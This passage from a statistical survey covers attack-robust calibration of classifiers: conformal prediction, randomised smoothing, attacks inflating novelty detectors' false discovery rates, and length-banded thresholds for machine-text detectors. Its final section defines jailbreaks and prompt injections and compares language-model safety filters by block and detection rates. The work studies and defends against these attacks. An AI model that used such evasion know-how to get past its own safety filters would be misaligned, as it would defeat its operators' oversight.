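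A loose upper bound on the worst score sets the threshold higher than necessary, which lowers detection but keeps the false-positive rate within the limit. If the user's bound allows for increases of 0.6, the worst-case rate is about 4%, and detection of unaltered class 1 inputs is 40% instead of 44%. An incomplete search can miss the worst score and set the threshold too low, so the false-positive rate can exceed the limit.

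### Prediction sets that survive an attack

Most work on this kind of calibration concerns conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The set leaves out a label if the input fits it much worse than the calibration examples fit their own labels. If the calibration sample contains only class 0, and the user flags an input whenever the set leaves out class 0, then 90% coverage gives a 10% limit on R0. This limit holds on average over calibration samples, which is the weaker of the two guarantees described earlier.

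Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, calibrate on attacked examples. They find that coverage changes monotonically with the strength of the calibration attack, so the user can choose a strength that gives the desired coverage. A single calibration strength can also keep coverage close to the target over a range of later attack strengths. This helps against attacks similar to those used in calibration, but it does not rule out a more effective attack.

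If a network is Lipschitz, its output provably changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, train networks for which this multiple is 1. If the multiple for the whole score is L, a perturbation of size r can raise the score by at most L × r. This bound is the same for every input, so the user only has to move the threshold by L × r, as in the running example.

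On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Massena and colleagues' sets contained 111 labels on average at r = 0.02. They aimed for 90% coverage and got 97.4%, so even this bound is fairly loose. A competing method based on random noise returned all 1,000 labels every time and took 7.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 for theirs. They tested the slower method on only 500 images, but on a sample of that size their own method still returned almost as few labels as before, 118.5 on average.

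The same bounds let a user check an ordinary threshold set without accounting for attacks. On a separate evaluation sample, the user counts how many examples an attacker could push across the threshold at each r, then adds a margin for sampling error. Massena and colleagues prove a version of this that holds for all r at once. With 5,000 evaluation examples and δ = 0.05, covering every r widens the margin from about 1.6 standard errors to about 4.4. The separate sample matters because Massena and colleagues found a mistake resembling overfitting in an earlier guarantee that didn't use one.

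The method covers only changes measured by straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature. It also needs a network with a known, small Lipschitz constant, which excludes many existing models.

### Adding noise before classifying

Randomised smoothing works with any model. The user adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of an input, then classifies the noisy version. Each input x has a flagging probability p, the chance that the model flags its noisy version.

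If the attacker shifts x by a distance r, the whole cloud of possible noisy versions shifts by the same amount. The Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the largest effect this can have. Among all regions that have probability p under the original cloud, the one with the highest probability under the shifted cloud consists of the points where the shifted density is greatest relative to the original. For Gaussian noise, these are the points furthest along the direction of the shift. Measured in that direction, in units of σ, the region starts at −Φ⁻¹(p) and the cloud moves by r/σ. The new flagging probability is therefore at most

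Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

The bound depends on p, r and σ but not on the classifier. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applies the same lemma to backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a pattern in training examples so that the trained model misclassifies inputs that carry it. The defence makes many noisy copies of the training set, trains a model on each and combines the models' outputs. The combined prediction stays the same if the total size of the planted patterns is below a calculable radius. Training that many neural networks takes a lot of computation, and the result applies to individual predictions, not R0.

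A user who wants to limit R0 needs a bound for class 0 as a whole, in which p varies from one input to another. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, prove the step that makes this possible, in terms of coverage. In terms of false positives, the bound is a concave function of p, because it rises steeply at first and then flattens. The average of a concave function is never more than its value at the average, so

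worst-case R0 ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(R0) + r/σ)

where R0 is the false-positive rate on noisy but unattacked inputs. For example, let r/σ be 0.5, and suppose half of class 0 has no chance of being flagged while the other half has a 3.2% chance. R0 is then 1.6%. An attack can raise the 3.2% to at most 8.8% and leaves the other half at zero, for an average of 4.4%. The formula allows 5%.

To keep the worst-case rate at 5%, the user runs the umbrella algorithm on noisy calibration examples with a stricter limit.

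| r/σ | Limit to use in calibration | Smallest calibration sample, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 59 |
| 0.25 | 2.9% | 102 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 186 |
| 1 | 0.41% | 732 |

The guarantee holds only if the attacker doesn't know the noise in advance. If the user reuses the same noise, the attacker can tailor the change to it. Even fresh noise, like the random flagging in Huber's test, offers little protection if the attacker can keep resubmitting an item.

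### The price of noise

The noise obscures the attack, but it also makes the classes harder to tell apart. In the running example with r = 0.5 and σ = 1, each class has a variance of 2 after the noise is added, and the threshold on the noisy score has to be 3.03. The classifier then detects 23% of unaltered class 1 inputs and 14% of evading inputs, compared with 44% and 26% when the user only moves the threshold by r. Less noise keeps the classes more distinct but requires a stricter limit, and no choice of σ raises detection of unaltered inputs above about 24%.

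Part of this loss comes from the averaging step. The worst-case false-positive rate in this example is 3.7% rather than 5%, because flagging probabilities differ so much between class 0 inputs. The user can recover some of the loss by estimating p separately for each calibration example, applying the bound to each estimate and averaging the results. With plenty of data, this raises detection from 23% to 28%, but it requires classifying many noisy copies of every calibration example.

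Smoothing is therefore a poor choice when the user can calculate worst scores directly. It makes more sense for models too large for that calculation, provided the classes remain distinguishable after the noise is added.

The method in *One Sample is Enough* needs only one noisy copy of each input at prediction time, while earlier noise-based methods had to average many. On ImageNet, its prediction sets were about as small as those of a leading method that used 64 to 128 copies. With a large model that first removes noise from the image, processing 5,000 images took under three minutes instead of almost six hours. However, the prediction set for a given image varies more with the random noise drawn.

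Zargarbashi and colleagues also report smaller sets than Lipschitz-based methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. Massena and colleagues, however, found that their Lipschitz method beat the noise-based ones. The two groups used different noise methods and different networks, so we can't tell from either comparison which principle is better.

A follow-up paper, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), applies the idea to certificates. A certificate confirms that no change of size r or less could have altered the prediction for a particular input. Computing a standard smoothing certificate requires classifying about 2,000 noisy copies of each image. The new method approves a prediction after a single extra pass if a quickly computed measure, such as the model's confidence, is above a cutoff. Calibration sets the cutoff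 so that, on average, at most 5% of inputs are approved after an attack has changed their prediction.

On ImageNet, with r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the standard method certified 70% of images. The faster method approved 56%, with a measured error of 2.3%, and needed 51 passes per image, 50 of them to choose the label. Running the standard certificate on the images that the faster method rejected raised the total to 72% but took 829 passes. The 5% limit is an average over all classes, so a user with an NP limit would have to calibrate on class 0 alone.

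### Protecting only one class

Many attackers, such as phishing scammers, only want to evade detection. *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks* (Pfrommer, 2023) argues that certifying robustness for both classes is unnecessarily broad in such cases, and proposes a network that certifies only class 1.

The network computes a convex function g of the input's features and flags the input if g is positive. A convex function never drops below its tangent plane. From a flagged input, g can therefore fall no faster than its gradient at that point, and it stays positive within a radius of

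g / (Lipschitz constant of the feature map × size of the gradient of g)

The radius is larger when the prediction is more confident or the gradient is smaller. The tangent plane gives no upper bound on g, so the network has no certificate that an unflagged input will stay unflagged.

Calculating the radius takes milliseconds, whereas Pfrommer says that leading alternatives typically take several seconds even for small networks. But restricting the classifier to convex functions may reduce accuracy. A convex classifier can perfectly separate the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10's training images, but the network reached only 73.4% accuracy on those images without a feature map.

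These certificates protect detection but do not bound the worst-case false-positive rate. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the attacker only evades. In the running example with r = 0.5, the threshold can stay at 1.645, where R0 is 5% and the detector still catches 44% of evading inputs. Also guarding against induced false alarms would lower that share to 26%.

A user who is more concerned about false alarms than evasion could swap the classes and train g to be positive for class 0. The tangent plane would then bound how far an attacker could lower g, and calibration needs this bound on the worst score.

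### Estimating the attacker's change

With several features, the effect of an attack depends on how the difference between the classes is spread over them. In *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing*, Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2021) study two normal classes with means μ and −μ and an attacker who can change each feature by at most r. Without a defence, the usual rule is wrong at least half the time once r exceeds the sum of the squared entries of μ divided by the sum of their absolute values.

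If the means are 2 apart, as in the running example, and differ in only one feature, the attacker needs an r of 1 to reach that point. If the same distance is spread evenly over 100 features, an r of 0.1 is enough, because the score adds up the small changes to all the features.

The best rule against the worst attack shrinks each feature's contribution to allow for a change of r and ignores any feature whose mean is smaller than r, since the attacker could reverse its sign. This is too cautious if the actual attack is weaker. Puranik and colleagues instead estimate the attacker's change along with the class. For each class, they find the permitted change that would best explain the input, then calculate how much remains unexplained:

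C = Σ max(0, |x_i − m_i| − r)², summed over the features i

where m is the mean of the class. They choose the class with the smaller C. Small features still count, because differences of less than r from a class mean cost nothing but larger ones do.

Puranik and colleagues prove that this test approaches the performance of the best worst-case rule as the number of features grows. In simulations with fewer features, it was competitive under the strongest attack and balanced accuracy and robustness better under weaker ones.

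They treat both errors as equally serious, but a user could calibrate the difference between the two values of C to meet a limit on R0. The attacker's best move is to push every feature by r towards the other class, whatever the threshold. Each calibration example's worst score is therefore easy to calculate exactly, but this requires knowing the class means.

### When accuracy and robustness pull apart

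The best classifier for unaltered inputs may have a boundary that is easy to attack. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, show that the excess error under attack is comparable to the excess error without an attack plus the probability that an input lies close enough to the decision boundary for a change of at most r to move it across.

If the more probable class alternates over short distances, a classifier that follows each alternation keeps errors low on unaltered inputs, but leaves a strip of inputs along every boundary open to attack. Smoothing over the alternations removes these strips but causes some errors inside them.

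Zhang, Peng and Yang calculate how fast the errors can shrink as the number of training examples n grows. In one case with a single feature, the best classifiers for unaltered data have an excess error of order n^(−1/2). If the attacker can move inputs by r = n^(−1/2), the best robust classifiers have an excess error under attack of order n^(−3/8), but a classifier that keeps the best rate on unaltered data can achieve only n^(−1/3) under attack. No method attains both optimal rates over the whole class of distributions they consider. Keeping the best rate on unaltered data raises the excess error under attack by a factor of order n^(1/24), which is only about 1.8 for a million examples if constants are ignored, so the conflict may matter little in practice.

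These rates describe overall error and do not include a limit on false positives. The shape of the flagged region still matters to an NP user, because the worst-case R0 includes class 0 inputs near that region. Suppose class 0 is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the classifier flags 2% of that range, and r is 0.001. The worst-case R0 is 2.2% if the flagged part is a single interval away from the ends, and 4% if it consists of ten well-separated intervals. Under a strict limit, the user may do better to stop flagging small regions, even if they contain many class 1 items.

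### Attackers who exceed r

All these guarantees hold only for changes up to r. In the running example, if the user sets the threshold for r = 0.5 and the attacker moves scores by 1, the false-positive rate rises to 12.6%. If the attacker moves them by 1.5, it rises to 26%.

Current methods can often handle only tiny changes. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.14 spread evenly changes each value by less than a tenth of one step on a 255-step scale. An attacker who puts a sticker on an object or rewrites a sentence goes far beyond such a limit, even if a person would say nothing important has changed.

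Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, studies when a test can detect that someone has altered the inputs. The attacker sees a whole sample from N(0,1) and then moves every value up or down by a fixed amount. According to large-sample theory, a test on a million values can reliably detect this once the shift exceeds a threshold somewhere between about 0.6 and 0.85. Much smaller shifts would be detectable if the attacker had to choose the directions before seeing the sample.

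But an attacker who hides this way keeps the distribution of scores looking the same, so the share above the threshold barely changes. The attack can change which items the classifier flags, but it can't raise R0 substantially without distorting that distribution. A user with a batch of known class 0 items from after the attack could detect the distortion.

In network security, the attacker often controls some features completely and others not at all, so a single distance describes the threat poorly. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) points out that earlier certified methods take the scored features as given and then bound how far an attacker can shift the score. It proposes instead choosing the features so that the guarantee is exact. If the score doesn't depend on anything the attacker can change, the guarantee holds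 however large the change is, but the detector also loses any information those features carried about class 1.

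## Novelty detection: an attack on a finite-sample guarantee

Novelty detectors flag items that do not resemble a set of typical examples, such as fraudulent payments among genuine ones. The typical items form class 0 and the novelties form class 1. Some of these detectors come with a proof, valid at any sample size, that on average only a small share of the items they flag will be typical. Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection*, tested two such detectors against an attacker who alters typical items until they look new. The target share was at most 10%, but after the attacker altered 200 items in a batch of 1,000, one detector's share was between 43% and 70% on real data.

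### Conformal p-values and exchangeability

Both detectors give each item a score, with higher scores for more unusual items, and compare it with the scores of a calibration sample of n class 0 examples. The item's conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the item's) / (n + 1)

With 99 calibration examples, an item that outscores all of them has a p-value of 0.01. If three calibration scores are higher, the p-value is 0.04.

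The p-value's meaning depends on exchangeability. Items are exchangeable if shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent ones. If a class 0 test item is exchangeable with the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that its p-value is 0.04 or less is then 4%, whatever the distribution of scores.

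### The false discovery rate

A user checking a batch of items may care most about how many of the flagged items are false alarms. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of flagged items that belong to class 0, averaged over repeated draws of the data. The share counts as zero if the detector flags nothing. The false-positive rate, by contrast, is the share of class 0 items that the detector flags.

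The two can differ widely. Suppose a detector flags 1% of class 0 and 90% of class 1 in a batch of 1,000 items.

| Class 1 items in the batch | Class 0 items flagged | Class 1 items flagged | False-positive rate | Share of flagged items in class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7 | 270 | 1% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 9 | 90 | 1% | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 1% | 52% |

Like Hu and colleagues' posterior limit, the FDR depends on the class proportions. A fixed threshold therefore cannot control it in every batch.

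The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure adapts the threshold to the batch. The user chooses a target q for the FDR. The procedure sorts the p-values of the m items, finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most q × k/m, and flags the k items with the lowest p-values.

For example, suppose q is 10% and ten items have p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.25, 0.38, 0.52, 0.71 and 0.90. The cutoffs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to 0.10. The fourth p-value is the last one that meets its cutoff, so the procedure flags the first four items, including the second, whose p-value is above its cutoff.

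Because the cutoff depends on the whole batch, altering one item can change whether others are flagged. Suppose an attacker changes the item at 0.38 until it outscores every calibration example, so that its p-value falls to 0.01. The sixth-lowest p-value is now 0.06, which meets the sixth cutoff, so the procedure flags six items. The two additional flags are on the altered item and on one the attacker did not change.

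### Two detectors with a proof

The p-values in a batch are not independent, because they all depend on the same calibration sample. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every p-value in the batch is low too. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, prove that despite this dependence, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the FDR at or below q times the share of class 0 in the batch. For example, the bound is 9% if q is 10% and 90% of the items are class 0. Their detector is a one-class method, which learns its score only from class 0 examples.

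*Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) proposed AdaDetect, which also learns from the test items. It splits the class 0 examples into a training part and a calibration part, then trains a classifier to tell the training part from a mixture of the calibration part and the test items. Novelties occur only in the mixture, so a good classifier gives them higher scores. The same bound on the FDR holds as long as the score does not depend on the order of the items in the mixture.

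Learning from the test items greatly improves detection. In Marandon and colleagues' tests on card-payment data, AdaDetect with a random forest found 85% of the novelties, while the better of two one-class methods found 39%.

Both proofs need the class 0 test items to be exchangeable with the calibration examples. Neither proof restricts what novelties look like, so an attacker who only disguises novelties reduces detection but does not invalidate the proofs. Altering class 0 test items, however, breaks the exchangeability assumption. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2025), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied both kinds of attack on image classifiers and used the term "False Novelty" for attacks that make familiar items look new.

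### What the attacker knows and changes

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the attacker can alter only test items, so the training and calibration examples stay clean. The attack algorithms are designed to keep each change small, but the study sets no limit on how large a change can be.

The oracle attacker has all the data and knows the true class of every item. This attacker picks a fixed set of class 0 test items and moves each one across the boundary of a classifier trained on the true labels. The user then runs AdaDetect on the altered batch. If the batch has m items, of which m0 belong to class 0 and the attacker alters a, Zhang and colleagues prove that

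FDR after the attack ≤ q × (m0 − a)/m + a × E[1/R]

where R is the number of items flagged after the attack, counted as 1 if there are none, and E denotes an average. The second term allows for the detector flagging every altered item. With 900 class 0 items in a batch of 1,000, 200 of them altered and 300 items flagged, the bound is 7% + 67%, or 74%.

The first term covers the class 0 items that the attacker did not alter. These stay exchangeable with the calibration examples, even given the altered items and the novelties, because the attacker's classifier gives all of them the same label and ignores their order, so the original proof still applies to them.

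The bound guarantees the original target only against very small attacks. In a simulation with 1,000 test items, it guarantees an FDR of at most 10% for up to one altered item when the batch contains 100 novelties, and for up to nine when it contains 300.

The practical attacker has the test items but not the training data, the true classes or the detector's algorithm. The attacker asks the user to run the detector on the test items and trains a copy of it on the resulting labels. The attacker then picks items that were nearly flagged and changes each one until the copy flags it. The theorem does not cover this attack, because the copy depends on the detector's decisions, which may differ between exchangeable items.

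In the experiments, this attacker seems to have a little more information than the labels. It chooses the unflagged items with the lowest p-values, and someone who saw only labels would have to estimate those p-values.

### Results for AdaDetect

Zhang and colleagues used four public data sets: card payments, sensor readings from space shuttles, the KDD Cup 1999 network connections and features from mammograms. AdaDetect had 4,000 class 0 examples for training and 1,000 for calibration. Each batch had 900 class 0 items and 100 novelties, and q was 10%. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions for AdaDetect with random forests and 200 altered items. The ranges cover the results from two published algorithms for moving an item across a boundary.

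| Data | FDR before | FDR, oracle attack | FDR, practical attack | Detection before | Detection, practical attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 8% | 60–61% | 56–64% | 78% | 87–95% |
| Shuttle sensors | 1% | 65–68% | 66–70% | 84% | 96–99% |
| Network connections | 4% | 48–65% | 45–67% | 88% | 93–96% |
| Mammograms | 4% | 51–61% | 45–57% | 48% | 78–80% |

The practical attack did about as well as the oracle attack, except on the mammograms, where the detector had missed half of the novelties, so the attacker had poor labels to learn from. The attacker does not need to know what kind of model the user has. When the user used a random forest and the attacker used a neural network, the practical attack still raised the FDR to between 50% and 67%.

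The 1% FDR for the shuttle data before the attack looks oddly low. Marandon and colleagues measured 8%, and their exact formula gives 8% to 9% for a detector that flags about 85 items in this set-up. The formula applies only when no scores are tied, and random forests often produce ties, which might explain the difference. The FDR after the attack is so high that the FDR before it hardly matters.

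These averages also give a rough false-positive rate. For the card payments, the detector flagged about 78 novelties and 7 class 0 items before the attack, a false-positive rate of 0.8%. After the more damaging version of the practical attack, it flagged about 95 novelties and 169 class 0 items, a rate of 19%.

Detection rose as well. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attack pushes some missed novelties near the boundary over it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because detection also rose under the oracle attack, which alters only class 0 items. The Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff probably contributes, because it rises with the number of items flagged. It is a p-value of 0.0085 with 85 items flagged and 0.026 with 264, so borderline novelties pass it too. A user who monitored only the detection rate would see an improvement, although three times as many alerts ought to raise suspicion.

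Altering ten items had little effect, with the FDR between 7% and 10% on the four data sets. In a simulation with independent normal features, the oracle attack raised the FDR from 8% to 11% with ten altered items, 24% with 30, 36% with 50 and 67% with 200. Ten altered items thus added only three or four false alarms, while 50 added nearly 50. AdaDetect's training may explain this difference, because a classifier trained on a mixture with many altered items can learn to recognise them and then score them as novelties.

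Zhang and colleagues also tested a card-fraud detector against an earlier attack by Chen, Szechtman and Seri, which changes p-values directly. Changing 20 p-values raised the average number of flagged items from 55 to 90 and the FDR from 8% to 31%. Some of the extra flags must have fallen on items whose p-values the attack had left unchanged. But the attack chose items with p-values close to 1, and making such ordinary items look novel would take large changes to the data.

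### Results for the one-class detector

Zhang and colleagues tested the one-class method of Bates and colleagues on batches of 1,800 class 0 items and 200 novelties, and the attacker again altered 200 items. They used ordinary conformal p-values, which are valid only on average over calibration samples, and adjusted p-values, which are larger and are valid with high probability for the user's own calibration sample.

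| Data | FDR before | After the attack, ordinary p-values | After the attack, adjusted p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 8–9% | 45–48% | 41–45% |
| Shuttle sensors | 8–9% | 49–54% | 53–58% |
| Simulated normal data | 9–10% | 58–65% | 56–69% |

The adjustment did not help consistently. It protects against an unlucky calibration sample, and the calibration sample here was sound.

The one-class method had a somewhat lower FDR on real data than AdaDetect, but the set-ups differ too much to rank the detectors. A detector that flagged every novelty, every altered item and nothing else would have an FDR of 67% in the AdaDetect batches and 50% in the one-class batches, because the latter contain twice as many novelties. Zhang and colleagues also report no detection rates for the one-class method, so an FDR of 45% could mean 160 false alarms alongside 200 detected novelties, or 65 alongside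 80.

The one-class detector did need a more aggressive attack. Items that crossed the copy's boundary were often not extreme enough for the detector to flag, so the attacker had to train the copy to flag only the most extreme items. This is plausibly because the detector's score comes from clean class 0 examples alone and, unlike AdaDetect's, does not adapt to the altered batch.

### Whether the flagged items are errors

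The attack does not contradict either theorem, because both concern items drawn from the class 0 distribution, and an altered item no longer follows it. If the user counted altered items as novelties, AdaDetect would still be within its target under the oracle attack, because untouched class 0 items make up at most 7% of the flagged items on average. That might satisfy a user who wants to find tampered records, but it would not satisfy a bank that freezes the cards of 169 customers who are honest whether or not someone altered their payment records.

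Zhang and colleagues suggest training the detector on attacked examples, or using randomised smoothing to stabilise the scores or p-values, but they do not test any defence. Training on attacked examples may make the attack harder but does not restore a guarantee, and smoothing helps only against changes of limited size. A simpler precaution would be not to judge the same batch twice, since in the practical attack the attacker needs the detector's labels before submitting the altered items. This would not stop an attacker who could learn enough from earlier batches.

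They leave attacks on the training and calibration data to later work. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that if a few novelties get into the calibration sample by accident, the false-positive rate stays within its limit but the detection rate usually falls, as with random label errors. Its proof does not cover deliberate contamination.

### What carries over to the umbrella algorithm

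The umbrella algorithm's order-statistic threshold can also be written as a rule on conformal p-values. In the earlier example, where the threshold is the 99th lowest of 100 calibration scores, the rule flags items with a p-value of at most 2/101. Bates and colleagues use a result that implies the rule's true false-positive rate follows a Beta(2, 99) distribution across calibration samples, which agrees with the binomial formula.

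Zhang and colleagues did not attack a classifier with a fixed threshold, so we can only infer how one would behave under their attack. Such a classifier's guarantee does not cover altered class 0 items either. If an attacker altered 200 of 900 class 0 items and the classifier flagged all 200, a threshold with an average false-positive rate of 2/101 on unaltered items would flag about 24% of class 0.

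One advantage of a fixed threshold is that it does not move when the batch changes, so altered items cannot cause the classifier to flag untouched ones. The damage also does not depend on how many novelties the batch contains. With the average threshold, the attacker could get 27 of the 900 class 0 items flagged before the false-positive rate passed 5%.

If the user can limit the size of each change, a threshold built for bounded perturbations restores the limit on R0. Extending that protection to the FDR would need a further proof, because an attacker who sees the whole batch can make the p-values depend on one another in ways the existing theorems do not cover.

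## Text detectors and language-model safety filters

The attack on novelty detectors works because the attacker can alter class 0 items. In other uses, the attacker may be unable to alter those items, or may produce all of them. Detectors of machine-written text usually limit how often human writing is flagged, and an evader has no reason to alter human writing. The operator of a filter that screens requests to a language model can limit either how many legitimate requests it blocks or how many attacks it lets through. Disguised attacks reduce detection under the first limit but don't cause the filter to exceed it. Under the second, the attackers write all the items that the limit covers.

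### Why one threshold fails for texts of different lengths

*Reliably Bounding False Positives* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) puts human-written text in class 0 and machine-written text in class 1, so a false positive is human writing flagged as machine-written. Its method works with most existing detectors that score each text. Two of the strongest, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, use language models to measure how predictable the wording is. At their default thresholds, they flagged 9.8% and 7.7% of the human-written texts in one test.

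A straightforward way to limit a detector's false-positive rate to α is to score a calibration sample of n human texts and set the threshold at the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. Flagging texts that score above this threshold is the same as flagging those with a conformal p-value of at most α. This method kept the false-positive rate down, but it missed much of the machine-written text when α was small.

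Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss to text length, because longer texts tend to get higher scores. They report a correlation close to 1 between length and score. They presumably calculated it after grouping texts by length, since a correlation that high across individual texts would mean length alone almost determined the score.

A variant of the running example shows the effect. Suppose half of all texts are short and half are long, and every long text scores 1 point higher because of its length, whether written by a human or a machine.

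| Thresholds | R0, short | R0, long | Detection, short | Detection, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.34 for all texts | 1% | 9% | 37% | 75% |
| 1.645 for short, 2.645 for long | 5% | 5% | 64% | 64% |

The overall R0 is 5% in both rows. With one threshold, nine out of ten false positives are long texts written by people, and most short machine-written texts go undetected. Separate thresholds spread the false positives evenly and raise overall detection from 56% to 64%.

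### A threshold for each length

Zhu and colleagues therefore sort the human texts into bands by length, usually 100 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one), and set a threshold within each band. They compare a new text only with human texts of similar length. The proof requires the calibration texts and later human texts to be independent draws from one distribution. Sorting by length preserves that property within each band because the band depends only on the text.

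In a band with 499 human texts and a 1% limit, the threshold is the 495th lowest score, so four texts lie above it. R0 in that band averages 5/500, or exactly 1%, across calibration samples. This is control in expectation, the weaker of the two guarantees described earlier, and 44% of calibration samples would give the band an R0 above 1%. With δ = 0.05, the umbrella algorithm would leave only one text above the threshold, for an average R0 of 0.4%.

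Setting a separate threshold for each band also requires more data. The method needs at least 99 human texts in a band to set a threshold for a 1% limit, and 199 for a 0.5% limit. A user would need at least 528 texts in each band to have 95% confidence that R0 is at most 1% in all ten bands at once, with δ divided equally among them. Zhu and colleagues calibrated on 5,000 texts in total, an average of about 500 per band for a detector that reads up to 1,024 tokens.

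Using the same false-positive rate at every length does not always give the best detection. It matches the NP oracle in the example only because the two classes are equally far apart at both lengths. If long texts were easier to tell apart than short ones, the oracle's false-positive rates would generally differ between the two lengths. In some of Zhu and colleagues' tests with loose false-positive limits, the separate thresholds slightly reduced detection.

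### False positives and detection in tests

To test the method, Zhu and colleagues built RealDet, a collection of about 848,000 texts in English and Chinese. It covers 15 kinds of source, including news, film reviews and medical questions, and 22 language models. They also used the existing collections M4, RAID and MAGE. They always drew the calibration and test texts from the same collection, which guaranteed that the method's main assumption held.

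They show most of the false-positive rates only in charts, but their tables give detection rates and F1 scores, which combine detection with the share of flagged texts that really are machine-written. Since the test sets had equal numbers of human and machine texts, the false-positive rate follows from these two figures:

R0 = 2 × detection/F1 − detection − 1

For Binoculars on RealDet, the formula gives 0.72%, which matches the figure Zhu and colleagues report in a separate comparison. The next table applies the formula to their results for a 1% limit. The last column gives the detection rate for a single threshold that flags 1% of the human test texts.

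| Detector and data | R0, separate thresholds | Detection, separate thresholds | Detection, one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, M4 | 0.88% | 67% | 65% |
| Binoculars, RAID | 1.37% | 70% | 68% |
| Binoculars, MAGE | 0.96% | 76% | 56% |
| Binoculars, RealDet | 0.72% | 86% | 79% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, M4 | 1.16% | 62% | 61% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, RAID | 1.07% | 65% | 65% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, MAGE | 1.04% | 68% | 57% |
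| Fast-DetectGPT, RealDet | 1.14% | 73% | 64% |

Zhu and colleagues describe the false-positive rates as consistently within the limit, but five of these eight rates are slightly above it. This does not contradict a guarantee that holds only on average, and sampling error in calibration and testing could explain differences of this size. Someone who needs R0 to be below 1% should calibrate for a stricter limit.

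The gain in detection is large on MAGE, where Binoculars' detection rate at a 0.5% false-positive limit rose from 29% to 73%. It is small or absent on RAID, where the higher false-positive rate may explain part of Binoculars' improvement. The newest of the 22 models in RealDet is DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, so these figures may not hold for text from 2026 models.

Human writing also varies between settings, which can raise a detector's false-positive rate even without an attacker. When Zhu and colleagues calibrated Binoculars to a 1% false-positive limit on only one kind of text (news, scientific abstracts or online forum answers), its false-positive rate on other collections was higher than after calibration on more varied text.

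If 100 out of 10,000 essays were machine-written, Binoculars would flag about 86 of those 100 at the rates measured on RealDet, along with 71 essays written by humans. Zhu and colleagues strongly oppose using their results as direct evidence for punishing anyone.

### Editing the machine's text, or the writer's

To simulate evasion, Zhu and colleagues ran machine-written texts through a paraphrasing program, or randomly inserted, deleted or replaced 1% or 3% of the tokens. Detection fell further with heavier editing, but in every case the detectors caught more machine-written texts with separate thresholds than without them. Zhu and colleagues show these results only as curves.

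None of this affects the false-positive rate, R0, because the human texts and the thresholds stay the same. An evader can also choose a text length in the band where detection is weakest, which reduces detection without changing R0.

Zhu and colleagues did not test attacks on human text because they considered it pointless to evade detection with human writing. But someone may instead want human writing to be flagged, for instance to discredit its author. If a rival or an editor could change a text enough to raise its score, the limit on false positives would no longer cover that text. Experiments on machine-written text cannot show how much ordinary editing can raise a real detector's scores on human writing.

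The same changes can also happen without malice, as when a person has a program polish their draft. Polished drafts fit neither class neatly. If the calibration sample contains only unpolished writing, the guarantee does not extend to them, whichever class the user thinks they belong to.

### Safety filters that protect legitimate requests

Operators of language models often add filters, or guardrails, that block harmful requests before the model answers. Attacks include jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model processes, such as an email or web page.

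In the most direct use of the Neyman-Pearson approach, legitimate requests are class 0 and attacks are class 1, so R0 is the share of legitimate requests that the filter blocks. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), uses this false-positive rate to measure how much a filter hinders ordinary users.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) proposes a filter that scores a request by the internal state it produces in the model just before the model starts to answer. The score is the distance from known legitimate examples minus the distance from known attacks, so it rises as a request looks more like an attack. The study presents this score as an approximation to the log-likelihood ratio, but it sets the threshold to maximise a mix of two accuracy measures rather than to meet a limit on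 R0.

The study compared two versions of this filter, KCD and MCD, with earlier filters on a balanced mix of text and image requests. KCD measures the distance to nearby examples, while MCD fits a normal distribution to each set of examples. The table gives averages for two models that accept images. For KCD and MCD, it uses the model layer with the lowest R0 among the three layers reported.

| Filter | R0, LLaVA | Detection, LLaVA | R0, Qwen | Detection, Qwen |
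|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 65% | 97% | 45% | 85% |
| JailGuard | 35% | 86% | 52% | 64% |
| HiddenDetect | 17% | 80% | 37% | 85% |
| KCD | 10% | 94% | 18% | 96% |
| MCD | 15% | 97% | 24% | 98% |

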